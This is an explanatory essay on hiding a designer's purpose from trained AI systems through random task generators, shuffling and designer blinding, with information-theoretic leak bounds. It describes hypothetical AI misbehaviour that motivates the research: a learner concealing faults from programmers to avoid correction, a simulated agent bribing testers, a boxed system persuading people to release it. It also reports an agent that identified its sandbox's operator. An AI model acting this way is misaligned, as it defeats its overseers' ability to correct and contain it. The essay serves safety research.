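# Hiding a designer's purpose from a learning system: random tasks, shuffled order and designer blinding

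## What tasks can reveal about whoever chose them

Machine learning systems get their abilities from practice on tasks, and people nearly always choose those tasks, so the tasks can reveal what the people wanted. If a program trains on ten thousand arithmetic problems and all of them concern loan repayments, that is fairly good evidence that somebody wanted help with loans, even if nobody said so. Hiding a designer's purpose means arranging the training so that the tasks carry as little of this evidence as possible. The designer can draw tasks at random, shuffle them, remove signs of teaching, and keep later decisions from affecting what the system sees. The interest in doing so comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from causing harm, although proposals in that field mostly concern facts about the world rather than tasks.

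Suppose an agent (a program that takes actions and receives scores for them) is trained on grid mazes. It sees the squares around it, steps in one of four directions, and gets a point when it reaches the exit. This agent is the learner. The designer is the person or group that chooses its mazes, in this case a firm that wants a controller for robots carrying parcels around a warehouse. Producing that controller is the designer's purpose, whereas the goal within each maze is only to reach the exit. The agent learns nothing unless it discovers the goal, but it can become very good at mazes without discovering the purpose. The task stream is the whole sequence of mazes the agent receives during training, including their order and scoring.

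The firm would probably not draw its mazes by hand but write a generator, a program that turns random numbers into mazes according to fixed settings, such as grids between 5 and 20 squares wide with walls on about a third of the squares. Letting a generator instead of a person set the details of each task is called procedural randomization. The firm might also plan the order or mixture of mazes, usually going from small to large. This plan is called a curriculum, or an adaptive curriculum if the next maze depends on how the agent has done so far. With enough variety, the agent may become a meta-learner, a system that has practised on many tasks and therefore learns new ones of the same family quickly. In an unfamiliar maze, it explores for a few attempts and then heads straight for the exit. Meta-learners matter here because they learn what their tasks have in common, which is where a designer's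 habits would show up.

### Four channels

The content of the tasks gives the clearest evidence of their designer's purpose. Mazes that suit a warehouse have long parallel aisles, room to turn at the ends, and exits along one wall. Generating mazes at random does not remove this evidence, because the generator's settings are also chosen, and a setting that puts aisles into every maze still reflects the firm's choice. Any pattern left in the stream after randomization is a residual regularity. Some residual regularities point to a purpose, but others are accidents of programming. For example, many maze programs produce only grids with an odd number of squares to a side because they alternate cells and walls, which is unrelated to the firm's work with parcels.

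The order of tasks can also be evidence about whoever chose them. A random shuffle of ten mazes of different sizes puts them in order from smallest to largest once in 3,628,800 times, so an agent that meets them in that order has strong reason to think that something sorted them, but much weaker reason for any view about what the sorter wanted. Shuffling the mazes removes the evidence in their order but doesn't change their layout, including the aisles.

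Examples can also reveal that someone chose them by being too helpful. Suppose doors in the mazes come in 100 widths and the agent fits only through those above a certain width. Two doors are enough to locate the threshold: the widest one that stops the agent and the narrowest one that lets it through. A random draw of two different widths produces that pair once in 4,950 times on average, while a person who knows the threshold and wants the agent to learn it would pick the pair deliberately. Choosing examples because they will help the learner reach the right conclusion is called pedagogical sampling. Shuffling doesn't hide it, because the pair is just as informative in either order. It also implies more about the chooser than a sorted list does, because a person can sort mazes by size without knowing the threshold but must know it to pick those two doors deliberately.

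The last channel is selection and reward. The firm may subtract a point whenever the agent brushes a wall, a penalty that makes little sense for a maze but would suit work around glassware. It may review its agents weekly and drop the slow ones, or throw out a batch of mazes because it disliked how the agents solved them. Even if the generator is fully random, the mazes the surviving agent has seen and the scores it has received now depend on what people wanted after the mazes were generated.

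The channels overlap (an adaptive curriculum, for example, works through both order and selection), but a remedy for one can leave the others unaddressed. A system can also learn about its designer from sources other than the tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked a coding agent to find out what it could from inside one of the institute's sandboxes. The agent identified the organisation by name and worked out the full name of the person running it.

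### Why anyone would want the learner not to know

The motive for hiding a designer's purpose is easiest to see in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Programmers who find a fault in a system's objective will want to repair it. A learner that is aware of this has an incentive to conceal the fault, because its present objective will probably go unmet once people have changed it. To reason this way, the learner must know that it has programmers, that they want something, and that what they want differs from what the scoring rewards. A learner that knows nothing about its makers has less basis for working out when it might please or deceive them.

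*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a proposed agent that runs in a simulation so that people can judge it before they build it. The agent's model of its environment may include the information that people constructed the simulation and are using it to test the agent. The agent might then try to bribe the users by offering to serve their private ends in the real world if they tamper with the simulation in its favour. An agent that believed the simulation was all of reality would not know of anyone to bribe.

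In the 2019 essay "Thoughts on Human Models", Kumar and Garrabrant argued more broadly for caution about designs that model people at all, because a system that has learned little about people is further from being able to manipulate them. The main counterargument is that a system tends to learn about people when they watch over its reasoning and correct it, so a rule against human models gives up a safeguard that might be worth more than the system's ignorance. The maze example involves the same tradeoff, since the firm's weekly inspection is both a safety check and a way for the system to learn about people.

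It also seems clear that many failures can occur even when the learner knows nothing about its designer. Taylor and colleagues describe a learner that plays video games for points and finds glitches that give it very high scores. It doesn't need a theory about who wrote the game to do this. Hiding the designer affects only failures that depend on the learner's beliefs about the designer.

### Hiding the makers' world

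In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked how people could study machines more intelligent than themselves before giving them access to the world. He considered creating the machines in a computer simulation from which nothing can leak out, but argued that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless. People must be able to observe the system for it to be useful, and observing it lets information out. A clever enough system that knows something of human psychology could use what people see to persuade them to release it.

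Chalmers concluded that information must not leak into the systems' world either. The makers should not talk to the systems or give them access to facts about humanity, since human texts alone would let a very capable system model much of human psychology. Even then some information gets through, because people designed the world and "some inferences from design will be possible". He therefore advised minimizing quirks of design and any hints that the world is designed at all. In a footnote, he imagined the inhabitants searching for evidence of design that exposes their creators' weaknesses.

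This is probably the closest thing in the older literature to a rule for task streams, and a designer could read it as advice to look for residual regularities. But it is about the physics and contents of a world, and doesn't cover which tasks to set inside that world, in what order, or how to score them. Chalmers also raised a problem that removing regularities can't solve. A system far more intelligent than humans might think of the possibility that designers exist, and devise ways out, without any evidence of them. Removing evidence only keeps the system from growing more confident in that possibility.

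Jacob Cannell's 2022 proposal is closer to an engineering plan for such a virtual world. His agents live in a simulated sandbox, or simbox, where developers test whether an agent helps the others or tries to conquer them. In the simbox's dualist physics, minds are separate from matter and nothing can serve as a computer, so the agents cannot take apart their own brains or build new ones. (Chalmers had considered a similar separation and expected the inhabitants to become Cartesian dualists.) The agents are meant to have no concept of a utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for an agent, let alone of developers who might rewrite theirs.

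A critic of the simbox worried that its world must be realistic enough to show how an agent would behave in ours, but that each added realistic detail gives the agent more information to use. The critic also thought that some agents would notice when developers had changed their behaviour and that it would be hard to predict what they would infer, but on further thought saw no likely way for an agent to resist the change. Cannell's scheme hides the developers and the outside world, but not the developers' preferences. The testers are looking for agents that help others, and if they keep the designs that do and discard the rest, the designs they keep will carry a trace of that preference.

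### Hiding the self, or hiding people

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a brainstorming post in circulation by August 2019, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed hiding a system's own identity from it instead. The system would build a model of the world that contains no "me". It might learn from news stories that a research project is running on a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it is that project. To get a cure for cancer, the operators would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody, somewhere, discovers one in the next ten years, and then try the treatment it describes.

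Such a system may know a great deal about its designers as people in the world, but it lacks the link from them to itself. In discussion under the post, Byrnes said that a system needs to know both its own internal steps and what those steps cause before it can steer events through its own outputs. The proposal removes the first kind of knowledge and leaves the second alone. It is doubtful whether anyone can build such a system. One commenter argued that two of the post's three illustrations would probably give rise to self-aware systems and that nobody knows how to avoid this, and Byrnes withdrew the remaining illustration as not obviously right. Another commenter was sceptical of the alternative, scrubbing the data, and recalled working at an advertising firm that stripped personal details to the European legal standard but later found it could still narrow any customer down to about three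 people.

Byrnes says the design is incompatible with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the scores its actions earn, because such a system has a special place in its model for its own actions. The maze agent learns this way. The proposal therefore has little to offer someone who must train an agent on tasks, and it sets no conditions on the tasks.

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a way to train a system to answer questions honestly, but was unimpressed by it. Training may instead produce a system that predicts what a human would say, since that earns the same score. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy. A system that knew too little about humans, or about the details of its own training, might be unable to make the prediction and answer honestly instead.

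Christiano gave two reasons for doubt. The first is that anything people have made shows something about how they think and which concepts come naturally to them, so an environment with human products in it will leak that information. He thought moderate leakage might be tolerable, though it would make him uncomfortable. The second reason matters more for anyone designing a task stream. The system could learn to translate its own picture of the world into the human one, and the question-and-answer training alone supplies enough information for that, even if every other fact about humanity is hidden. The four channels (content, order, helpfulness and reward) rest on the same observation, although Christiano did not separate them.

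He also described the approach as a kind of "security through obscurity", the engineers' phrase for a system that is safe only while nobody knows how it works. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the method, and keep only the key secret. A designer who relies on a task generator might likewise assume that a capable learner will work out how the generator operates, and ask what it could then conclude about the designer's purpose. If many of the tasks are set in warehouses, keeping the random numbers secret will not hide that clue to the purpose.

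### A price for not learning

Vanessa Kosoy put the wish for selective ignorance into mathematics. The motivating case is a system that should be good at engineering while knowing little about people. Call the wanted domain D and the unwanted one E. Each has its own examples and its own measure of loss, that is, of how wrong a prediction is, and the two are correlated, so that learning about D tends to teach something about E. The designer picks a learning algorithm for D. An adversary then looks at that choice, picks a second algorithm, and uses what the first one learned to do as well as possible on E. The designer's payoff is

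−(expected loss on D) + α × (the adversary's expected loss on E),

where α is a positive number that sets how much the designer cares about ignorance relative to skill.

Kosoy's simplest example shows how the two terms can conflict. Every item in D has a label, 0 or 1, fixed by a fair coin, and the loss is the squared error. The labels carry no information about E, but how often each item appears does. The most accurate learner memorises the labels it has seen and answers ½ for all other items, so its answers reveal which items were in the sample, and therefore something about E. If the learner instead flips a coin for each unseen item and answers 0 or 1, the adversary learns nothing from its answers, but its expected loss on unseen items doubles from ¼ to ½. If the set of items is discrete, the extra loss shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

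Keeping a learner ignorant of something can therefore reduce its performance by a definite amount, and in favorable conditions the reduction shrinks with more data. Two features of the game limit what it shows about a hidden designer. First, the data are fixed and only the way the system learns from them can vary, whereas someone who controls a task stream chooses the data and usually leaves the learner unchanged. Second, the adversary is outside the system. Kosoy observed that a learner can scramble its internal representation so that outsiders get nothing from it, while the system may still be able to use the knowledge. Scrambling therefore gives no protection when the worry is how the system itself will use what it has inferred about its designer.

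A later version of the game drops the outside adversary, which Kosoy had come to think too paranoid. The learner also receives a sample of E, labeled as material it should not learn ("antitraining"), and must still reach a required accuracy on D. To apply this to mazes, the firm would have to give the agent examples of warehouse work and of the firm's intentions, and tell it to remain ignorant of them. This may work for a broad field such as psychology, but it looks self-defeating for hiding a purpose, unless a separate procedure reads the sample and the agent never does.

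### Ignorance as an incentive

Hiding one thing from a system can give it reason to study another. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposed "oblivious agents", whose utility function is partly a black box. Such an agent can have a possible outcome scored, but it cannot inspect the function. It forgets the score once it has acted and cannot delete anything else from memory. It is also penalized for whatever it learns about the hidden part.

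When designers correct such an agent, it learns something about the function hidden in the black box, but it also incurs a penalty. It therefore has reason to avoid corrections by doing what the designers would approve of. If correction is nearly certain after bad behaviour and nearly absent after good behaviour, the designers can deter bad behaviour by making the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain from it. The agent ends up modelling its designers' intentions, whatever the black box contains.

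Garcia regards this as a virtue. It is close to the worst outcome for someone who wants the learner to have no picture of its designer, and it arises from hiding the objective while leaving the designers visible. The argument also has weaknesses. The more confident an agent is that its deception will escape notice, the larger the penalty for getting caught must be. If bad behaviour is worth 10 points whether or not anyone notices, good behaviour is worth 1, and the agent is 99 per cent sure of escaping notice, the penalty has to exceed 900 points. Garcia concedes that the agent might do best by changing what its designers want, and offers no experiment, arguing that in 2024 no agent modelled other minds well enough for one.

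### The objection from discoverable facts

Taylor and colleagues object in general to schemes of this kind because they want methods that will still work on systems much more capable than today's. They consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. Their reason is that capability is largely the ability to discover facts and think of strategies, so the protection weakens as systems become more capable.

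An agent can discover its designer's purpose only if it has access to evidence of it. If the firm's mazes really contained no information about parcels, no agent could learn about parcels from them, however intelligent it was. But nobody can be sure that all such information has been removed, and the aisles suggest how easily some can remain. Once the agent is running in a warehouse, it has plenty of evidence of its purpose. Hiding a purpose in training can therefore at best delay its discovery until the system goes to work, unless the work reveals as little as the training did.

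Hiding a purpose may be worthwhile even if it only delays discovery. Chalmers thought that confining a vastly superhuman system was almost certainly hopeless, but he still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when makers could reasonably expect to observe systems for a while before they had any control over the outside world. A few months of ignorance could be enough for a system of limited ability, or for a test that depends on the system not adjusting its behavior for the examiner. Christiano preferred methods that work even when the system understands people and its own training well, and would return to hiding only if other approaches failed. That ranking seems right for very capable systems. It still leaves room for hiding as an aid to testing, a more limited role than most of the proposals give it.

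### Designer blinding, and the missing experiment

A more modest aim, borrowed from clinical trials, is designer blinding, though the term is not established in machine learning. In a blind trial, the patients do not know who is getting the drug and who the placebo, and often neither do the doctors who treat them and measure the results, so that nobody's hopes can influence the treatment or the measurements. In designer blinding, once the designer has fixed the generator, nobody's aims or knowledge of the learner influence which tasks appear. Staff who never see how the maze agent is doing cannot tailor its tasks by giving it an easier maze or a revealing pair of doors. But blinding the staff does not undo the settings of the generator, just as blinding the doctors does not undo the choice of drug, so whatever the firm put into those settings still affects the tasks.

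Three searches of preprints and one of the wider web, up to October 2026, found no experiment that trained a system with the stated aim of hiding its designer. The searches did not cover the work on maze agents or meta-learners in detail, so they may have missed a relevant result described in other terms. The closest experiments removed topics from language models' training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports models kept ignorant of a hazardous part of biology; its stronger filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A list of forbidden terms can find documents on biology, but no such list exists for a designer's purpose, which may show only in the proportions of otherwise innocent material.

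*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) came closer, since its filter removed writing about AI. Models that never saw this material misbehaved less in tests than models that had. The filter was meant to improve behaviour, and the comparison does not measure whether the filtered models knew any less about who had trained them or why. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1 per cent of the training text, helped far more than filtering did. On one set of questions, drawn from textbooks, it cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40 per cent to 6. At least for language models of that kind, showing the system what its designers wanted worked better than withholding the subject.

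## Deciding what to hide and calculating how much can leak

A designer has to decide what to hide from the learner. It could be that a designer exists, what the designer wants, or facts about what kind of creature the designer is. Some of these need much more hiding than others.

The designer's existence is the hardest thing to hide. The stream would have to look to the learner as if nobody had chosen it, and a long run of separate mazes, each with an exit and a point awarded for reaching it, hardly looks like that. Nobody knows what an undesigned stream of mazes would look like, so the firm has nothing to imitate. If the firm somehow succeeded, it would hide everything else too, because a stream that matches an undesigned one whoever the designer is cannot differ between designers.

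Hiding the purpose is easier, because the mazes can be obviously artificial as long as every purpose the learner might consider would have led to the same ones. If a game studio, a hospital and a parcel firm would all have run the same generator with the same settings, the learner can't tell from the mazes which of them made them.

They may still reveal something about what kind of being the designer is. The firm's grids run from 5 to 20 squares wide, and a learner that met enough such round numbers might suspect that its makers count in fives or tens, which has nothing to do with parcels. Christiano's worry that human products show how humans think applies here. To hide such facts, the firm would need settings that a very different designer might just as easily have chosen, and it is hard to know what those are.

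For most designers, the purpose seems the sensible thing to hide. G stands for the purpose in the calculations below, but they also work if G stands for either of the other two.

### The leak in bits

Start with a list of purposes the firm might have had and a probability for each. The entropy of the list, written H, measures the uncertainty in bits and is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right entry. Eight equally likely purposes have an entropy of 3 bits. Write G for the purpose and T for the task stream. The leak is the amount by which the stream reduces the uncertainty about the purpose:

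I(G;T) = H(G) − H(G|T),

where H(G|T) is the average uncertainty left after someone has seen the whole stream. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between G and T. If the stream always narrows the eight purposes down to two equally likely ones, the leak is 2 bits.

A small leak can be misleading. A learner that is already 99 per cent sure it has a designer has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty left on that point, so the stream can leak very little about it even though the designer has hidden almost nothing. The leak is also an average across streams. If one stream in a thousand gives away all 3 bits and the rest give away none, the leak is only 0.003 bits, but a firm that happens to draw that one stream reveals all 3.

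### Why a fixed generator limits the leak

Let S stand for the generator's settings, and suppose that the purpose affects the tasks only through S. The information that settings and stream together carry about the purpose can be divided up in two ways:

I(G;S,T) = I(G;S) + I(G;T|S)

I(G;S,T) = I(G;T) + I(G;S|T)

The term I(G;T|S) is what the stream adds for someone who already knows the settings. By assumption it is zero. The term I(G;S|T) is what the settings would add for someone who has already seen the stream, and it can't be negative. So I(G;T) is at most I(G;S), a result known as the data processing inequality. And since I(G;S) equals H(S) − H(S|G), where H(S|G) cannot be negative for a finite set of options,

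I(G;T) ≤ I(G;S) ≤ H(S).

A generator with eight settings and four options for each has 4⁸, or 65,536, possible configurations. The choice of configuration has at most 16 bits of entropy, so the stream can leak at most 16 bits about the purpose, however many mazes it contains.

Sixteen bits is enough to pick out one purpose from 65,536. If the learner has only eight purposes to consider, at most 3 bits can leak, so a ceiling of 16 gives no protection. The middle term, I(G;S), matters more because it measures how far the settings depend on the purpose. If only a parcel firm would turn on the setting for aisles, that one setting gives the purpose away. If the firm chose all eight settings at random, the entropy would be the full 16 bits, but the leak would be zero. A designer who can't say how other purposes would have changed the settings can fall back on the entropy as a ceiling.

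The count must also include everything else the designer chose, such as the generator's code, the scoring rule and the form in which the agent sees the maze, along with the obvious settings. A program of 10,000 bytes can hold up to 80,000 bits. Most of them probably have nothing to do with parcels, but the bound is now too high to be useful. Later decisions raise it further. Each revision of the firm's eight settings can add as many as 16 bits, and choosing a favourite batch of mazes from 1,024 random seeds can add as many as 10 bits. If people pick or drop individual mazes, or adjust an adaptive curriculum while they watch the agent, the purpose reaches the tasks without passing through S, and the bound no longer applies.

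### What a model of the designer is worth

The leak is how much a learner could find out about the designer's purpose. Whether training pushes the learner to find this out depends on how much a model of the designer would improve its score.

Suppose first that the learner's job is to predict its tasks, and that training scores it by log loss. If it gave probability p to what came next, it loses log₂(1/p) bits, so it loses 3 bits on a maze to which it gave a probability of 1/8. An ideal learner, called a Bayesian mixture predictor, would list all possible settings, give each a starting weight w, predict with the weighted average of their predictions, and update the weights by Bayes's rule as the mazes arrive. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) use such a mixture as the standard for a well-trained meta-learner in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*.

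The mixture gives the whole stream the probability

P(T) = Σₛ w(s) P(T|s) ≥ w(S) P(T|S),

because the sum includes the true settings S and none of its other terms is negative. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs,

log₂ 1/P(T) ≤ log₂ 1/P(T|S) + log₂ 1/w(S).

The left side is the mixture's total loss. The first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that knew the settings from the start. So a learner that doesn't know the settings loses at most log₂ 1/w(S) bits more, however long the stream, and its average excess per step shrinks in proportion to 1/t. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly shows that, for an infinite stream with no randomness, the prediction errors add up to at most the natural logarithm of 1/w. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that limits of this kind are tight,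 so no predictor could do significantly better in every case.

With a fixed generator, a model of the designer can help only by giving the true settings a higher starting weight. A learner with no such model might give all 65,536 configurations equal weight, and would then need 16 bits to specify the true one. Another learner models firms that want warehouse robots and the settings they would choose. It needs only 6 bits, including the bits that specify the model, so it saves 10. If the stream has a million mazes and each takes 100 bits to predict, those 10 bits are one ten-millionth of the 100 million total. A model that took more than 10 extra bits to specify would save nothing.

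The actual reduction in loss is close to the 10-bit limit. By Bayes's rule, a learner's excess loss is the logarithm of the factor by which its weight on the true settings has grown. Once both learners are sure of the settings, each one's excess loss is therefore the negative logarithm of its starting weight on them. From then on they make the same predictions, so the model of the designer gives no further advantage.

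This also means that most of the saving comes early, when a network that starts from random weights has no model of a parcel firm or anything else. By the time it could build one, it would probably have learned the density of walls from the mazes. There could be exceptions because, as *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) notes, the limit on the total gives only weak guarantees about any particular step. A setting that affects one maze in ten thousand would remain uncertain for a long time, and a model of the designer could still help with it late in training.

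The saving is much larger if a person picks every maze. Suppose modelling this person saves half a bit per maze, which means giving the maze that comes up about 1.4 times the probability it would otherwise have had. The model then saves 10 bits over the first 20 mazes and 500,000 over the million. That is only half of one per cent of the total loss, but it is 50,000 times the saving with the fixed generator, and it keeps growing for as long as the person keeps picking. This is the main quantitative argument for designer blinding, since fixing the generator in advance replaces a saving on every task with a single saving at the start.

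### How closely trained networks follow the theory

This analysis applies to ideal predictors, but the firm will be training a neural network. Ortega and colleagues explain why the two might behave alike. Training repeatedly draws a task at random, generates data from it and penalises the network by its log loss. The predictor with the smallest average loss is the Bayesian mixture over tasks, so a network that trained perfectly would match it even if nobody had programmed Bayes's rule into it. The theory assumes that the learner's set of possible sources includes the true source of the data.

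Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two levers with unknown payouts. The tasks were simple enough for the researchers to compute the ideal behaviour, and the trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from it. The researchers then looked for a translation between the networks' memory states and the ideal learner's. The ideal learner could stand in for the network very well, but the reverse was not always true. They attribute this to the network keeping more information than it needs. An ideal predictor of coin tosses stores only the numbers of heads and tails, whereas the network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different histories. A network may therefore retain a clue to the designer's purpose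 even when training does not require it.

The most direct measurement of what prior knowledge is worth comes from Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained one transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from coins that come up heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias at all. Tested on coins of the first sort, the transformer with the narrower experience lost 2.293 bits less over 256 predictions. The difference between the corresponding ideal predictors was 2.290. (When the unknown quantity is a continuous one such as a coin's bias, a saving of this kind is not strictly fixed, but each doubling of the sequence adds only about half a bit.)

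The one-off limit fails when the learner's hypotheses don't include the true source. Feder and Urbanke tested a transformer on a source outside the family it had trained on. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was still 2.309 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, close to the 2.237 they had calculated in advance. Similarly, if a network can't represent the maze generator properly, its error adds to its loss on every maze, and any idea that brings it closer to the generator, including an idea about the designer, could reduce that loss each time.

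Small networks also fell short of the ideal predictor when the sources had a hidden structure. In one test, two-layer models ended with an excess loss of about 0.14 bits per symbol, against 0.038 for the ideal predictor, while eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also reports that the gap generally shrinks as training and the number of examples per task increase. But even a gap of 0.01 bits per symbol is much larger than the saving from a model of the designer. If each maze takes 100 symbols to describe, the gap adds up to a million bits over the stream, and a saving of 10 bits would be negligible by comparison. A fixed generator is therefore unlikely to push a real network towards a model of its designer, though Feder and Urbanke's largest network had only 26 million parameters and their data were synthetic.

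These tests are also limited as evidence about hidden purposes. They mostly examine how a trained network works out the particular coin or source it is observing, which corresponds to working out the current maze in the maze stream. The network absorbs the generator's settings, which all the mazes share, into its weights over the whole of training, by a process that is not itself Bayesian updating. None of the experiments used data with a designer whose purpose could be inferred.

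Good prediction also doesn't show what a network believes. Feder and Urbanke warn that matching the ideal loss doesn't prove that a network computes the ideal beliefs. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example of two learners that start from different assumptions, see the same data point and make the same best guess, although one learner's belief has a single peak and the other's is split between two possibilities. The paper recovers a network's assumptions by having it generate many long continuations and measuring what those have in common. For a network trained on coin tosses, this recovered roughly the range of biases used in training. The method might reveal what a network expects of its mazes, but two networks could expect the same mazes even if only one of them represents a firm at all.

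### When the designer picks from a list

Some designers will train on a finite list of tasks instead of an endless supply. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), each task was to work out eight unknown coefficients from up to 16 noisy examples. Transformers trained on a short list behaved like an ideal learner who knew exactly which tasks were on it. The behaviour changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With longer lists and more data, the networks came to act as if the tasks came from the whole range the researchers had drawn the list from, even though sticking to the list would have given a lower training loss.

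A long list may therefore make it harder for a network to learn exactly which tasks a designer picked, but this protection looks fragile. Larger networks needed more tasks before they stopped tracking the list. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same two kinds of behaviour in three settings. With lists of medium length, the networks first treated the tasks as samples from the whole range and then, with more training, switched to tracking the list. In both sets of experiments, the lists were random samples with no purpose behind them. If a firm made a list of 100,000 mazes that all had aisles, a network would presumably learn that mazes in general have aisles.

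Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch by proposing that a network adopts a more complicated way of predicting only when it reduces loss enough to justify the added complexity. If the same holds for models of a designer, a network would almost certainly not form one that reduced its loss by only 10 bits, but it might form one that reduced it by 500,000.

### Learning from scores

The maze agent learns from points rather than log loss, so it gains nothing by predicting the colour of the walls if the colour never affects its route. The mixture bounds also don't apply directly, because *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* assumes that the learner's decisions do not influence what happens next, whereas the agent's steps determine which squares it sees.

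*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compares agents trained on scores alone with agents that also had to predict their next observation and reward. On most tasks both kinds scored close to the best possible, but the internal states of the score-only agents matched ideal beliefs less closely. In the hardest test of information-seeking, one of ten levers gave 5 points and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh lever gave 1 point or less, and the exact amount showed which lever gave 5. The score-only agents learned to pull the eleventh lever first but did not consistently use what it showed. The agents that also made predictions learned the best strategy.

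A learner trained only on scores may thus overlook clues that a predictor would use, including clues about its designer. A firm that adds a prediction task to speed up learning, as is common, loses some of that advantage. But scores can also make a little information very valuable. Knowing which of the ten levers is the good one takes only 3.3 bits and is worth 4 points on every pull. If the agent could raise its score in a similar way by inferring something about the firm, such as which behaviour the weekly inspection rewards, the tiny saving in log loss would badly understate its incentive to do so.

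### Rules without aims

A learner may achieve even a large saving without modelling anyone's aims. If the person picking mazes favours long aisles, the learner can record that long aisles are common and predict accordingly. The 500,000 bits are the advantage over a learner that ignores the selection. If a simple rule like this one saves 0.48 of the 0.5 bits available on each maze, a full model of the person adds only 0.02 bits per maze, or 20,000 bits over the stream.

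That is still 2,000 times the saving from a fixed generator. People's choices are probably harder to reduce to a rule than the example implies, because people get bored, change their minds and respond to what the agent did last week. Each change has to be added to the plain rule, whereas a good model of the person might predict it. The calculation in bits doesn't show what would make a learner treat such a pattern as evidence of aims.

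## Choosing a generator of random tasks

A fixed generator limits how much the task stream can reveal about its designer's purpose, but how much it does reveal depends on which generator the designer chose. Generators differ mainly in how much of each task a person wrote, and the table lists them from most to least hand-written.

| Generator | What is random | What stays fixed | What the fixed part gives away |
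|---|---|---|---|
| Template with random details | A few values, such as the payouts of two levers | The rules, the options and what earns a point | The exact skill the designer wants |
| Parametrized family of worlds | The layout of each world, within set ranges | The kinds of part a world can have, and the ranges | The type of problem, such as finding a way through space |
| Combination of modules | Which parts go into each task | The list of parts | The field the designer works in |
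| Random programs | The rule behind each task | The programming language, the size limits and any filter | Little about the purpose, more about the designer's computing habits |

The parcel firm's maze generator is a parametrized family of worlds. If the firm instead chose the option higher in the table, a single warehouse plan with parcels in random places, nearly everything in the tasks would point to its business. With a generator from lower in the table, it would be more plausible that a hospital or a game studio was running the same one, but the agent would get less practice at anything like a warehouse.

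### One form for bandits, objects and mazes

The two-lever bandit is a typical template, since only the levers' chances of giving a reward change from task to task. Miconi (2023), in *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks*, wanted a program that could produce new such task families, each with its own rules and random details. He wrote a general form that includes bandits and several other well-known families as special cases, and had the program fill it in at random.

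The form describes a task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent sees only the signal that its current state displays, which may be blank or shared with other states. In each state the agent picks an action, and a table gives the probability of each possible next state. Points come from an ordered list of rules, such as "action 1 in state 2 earns a point with probability 0.5". A rule can leave the state or the action unspecified, and later rules override earlier ones. To turn one task into a family, the designer or the program marks some entries as variables, and the generator draws new values for only those entries in each task.

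The two-lever bandit needs only one state, with no signal. Both actions lead back to it, and the variables are the two payout probabilities, which the generator draws uniformly between 0 and 1. In the Harlow task, which goes back to the psychologist Harry Harlow's work in 1949, the agent repeatedly sees one of two unfamiliar objects and must either select it or ignore it. It earns a point for selecting the good object or ignoring the bad one. One state displays the good object and another displays the bad one. The variables are the objects' appearances, so the agent has to learn again in every task which object is good.

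Two additions let the form cover more families of tasks. A "special state" is a variable that names a state, so the reward can move from one place to another between tasks. Miconi uses it for the Daw two-step task, in which each of two opening actions usually leads to a different second state, and only one of those states brings a good reward. A "flag" is a switch that records something the agent has met or done. In a T-maze, the signal at the start sets the flag, and the flag determines whether a left or a right turn earns the point at the far end.

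Full mazes are harder to fit into the basic form. Miconi notes that a two-dimensional layout has regularities that random generation would be unlikely to produce, so he adds the grid by hand, with an action for each direction, transitions only between neighbouring squares, and the agent's coordinates as part of the signal. For example, if there are nine states and four actions, and every action in every state leads to a state drawn at random, only about one draw in 2 × 10²⁸ will produce a three-by-three grid in which walking into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. The firm's mazes therefore reveal that somebody wanted two-dimensional space, even before the agent has seen an aisle. That narrows down the purpose only slightly, because many designers want agents that can find their way around.

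The form of the tasks involves other choices too. In Miconi's examples, there are two actions, every task starts in state 0, every reward is one point, and each episode lasts a fixed number of steps. These conventions keep the descriptions short and probably reveal nothing about the designer's purpose. The ingredients of the tasks reveal more, because signals whose meaning changes from task to task, uncertain rewards, and doors that need a key first are common in animal-learning experiments and earlier tests for meta-learners. An agent that met thousands of such task families would have some reason to think its designer cared about learning quickly by trial and error.

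Miconi shows three families that the program generated. In one, the agent scores by entering state 2, but only after it has entered a special state that changes from task to task, so the program had produced a crude key-and-door task by accident. Miconi picked the three because they looked interesting, so they don't show how often random families resemble anything familiar. This is harmless in a paper, but a designer who picked training families this way would again be choosing their content by hand.

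Many random task families are useless for training a meta-learner, either because nothing varies between tasks or because the rewards vary but the same behaviour is always best, so the agent has nothing to find out. To filter out the second kind, Miconi proposes drawing several tasks from a family, computing the best behaviour for each, and trying each of those behaviours on all the other tasks. If they all do as well as each task's own best behaviour, the family is discarded. The tasks are small enough to solve exactly.

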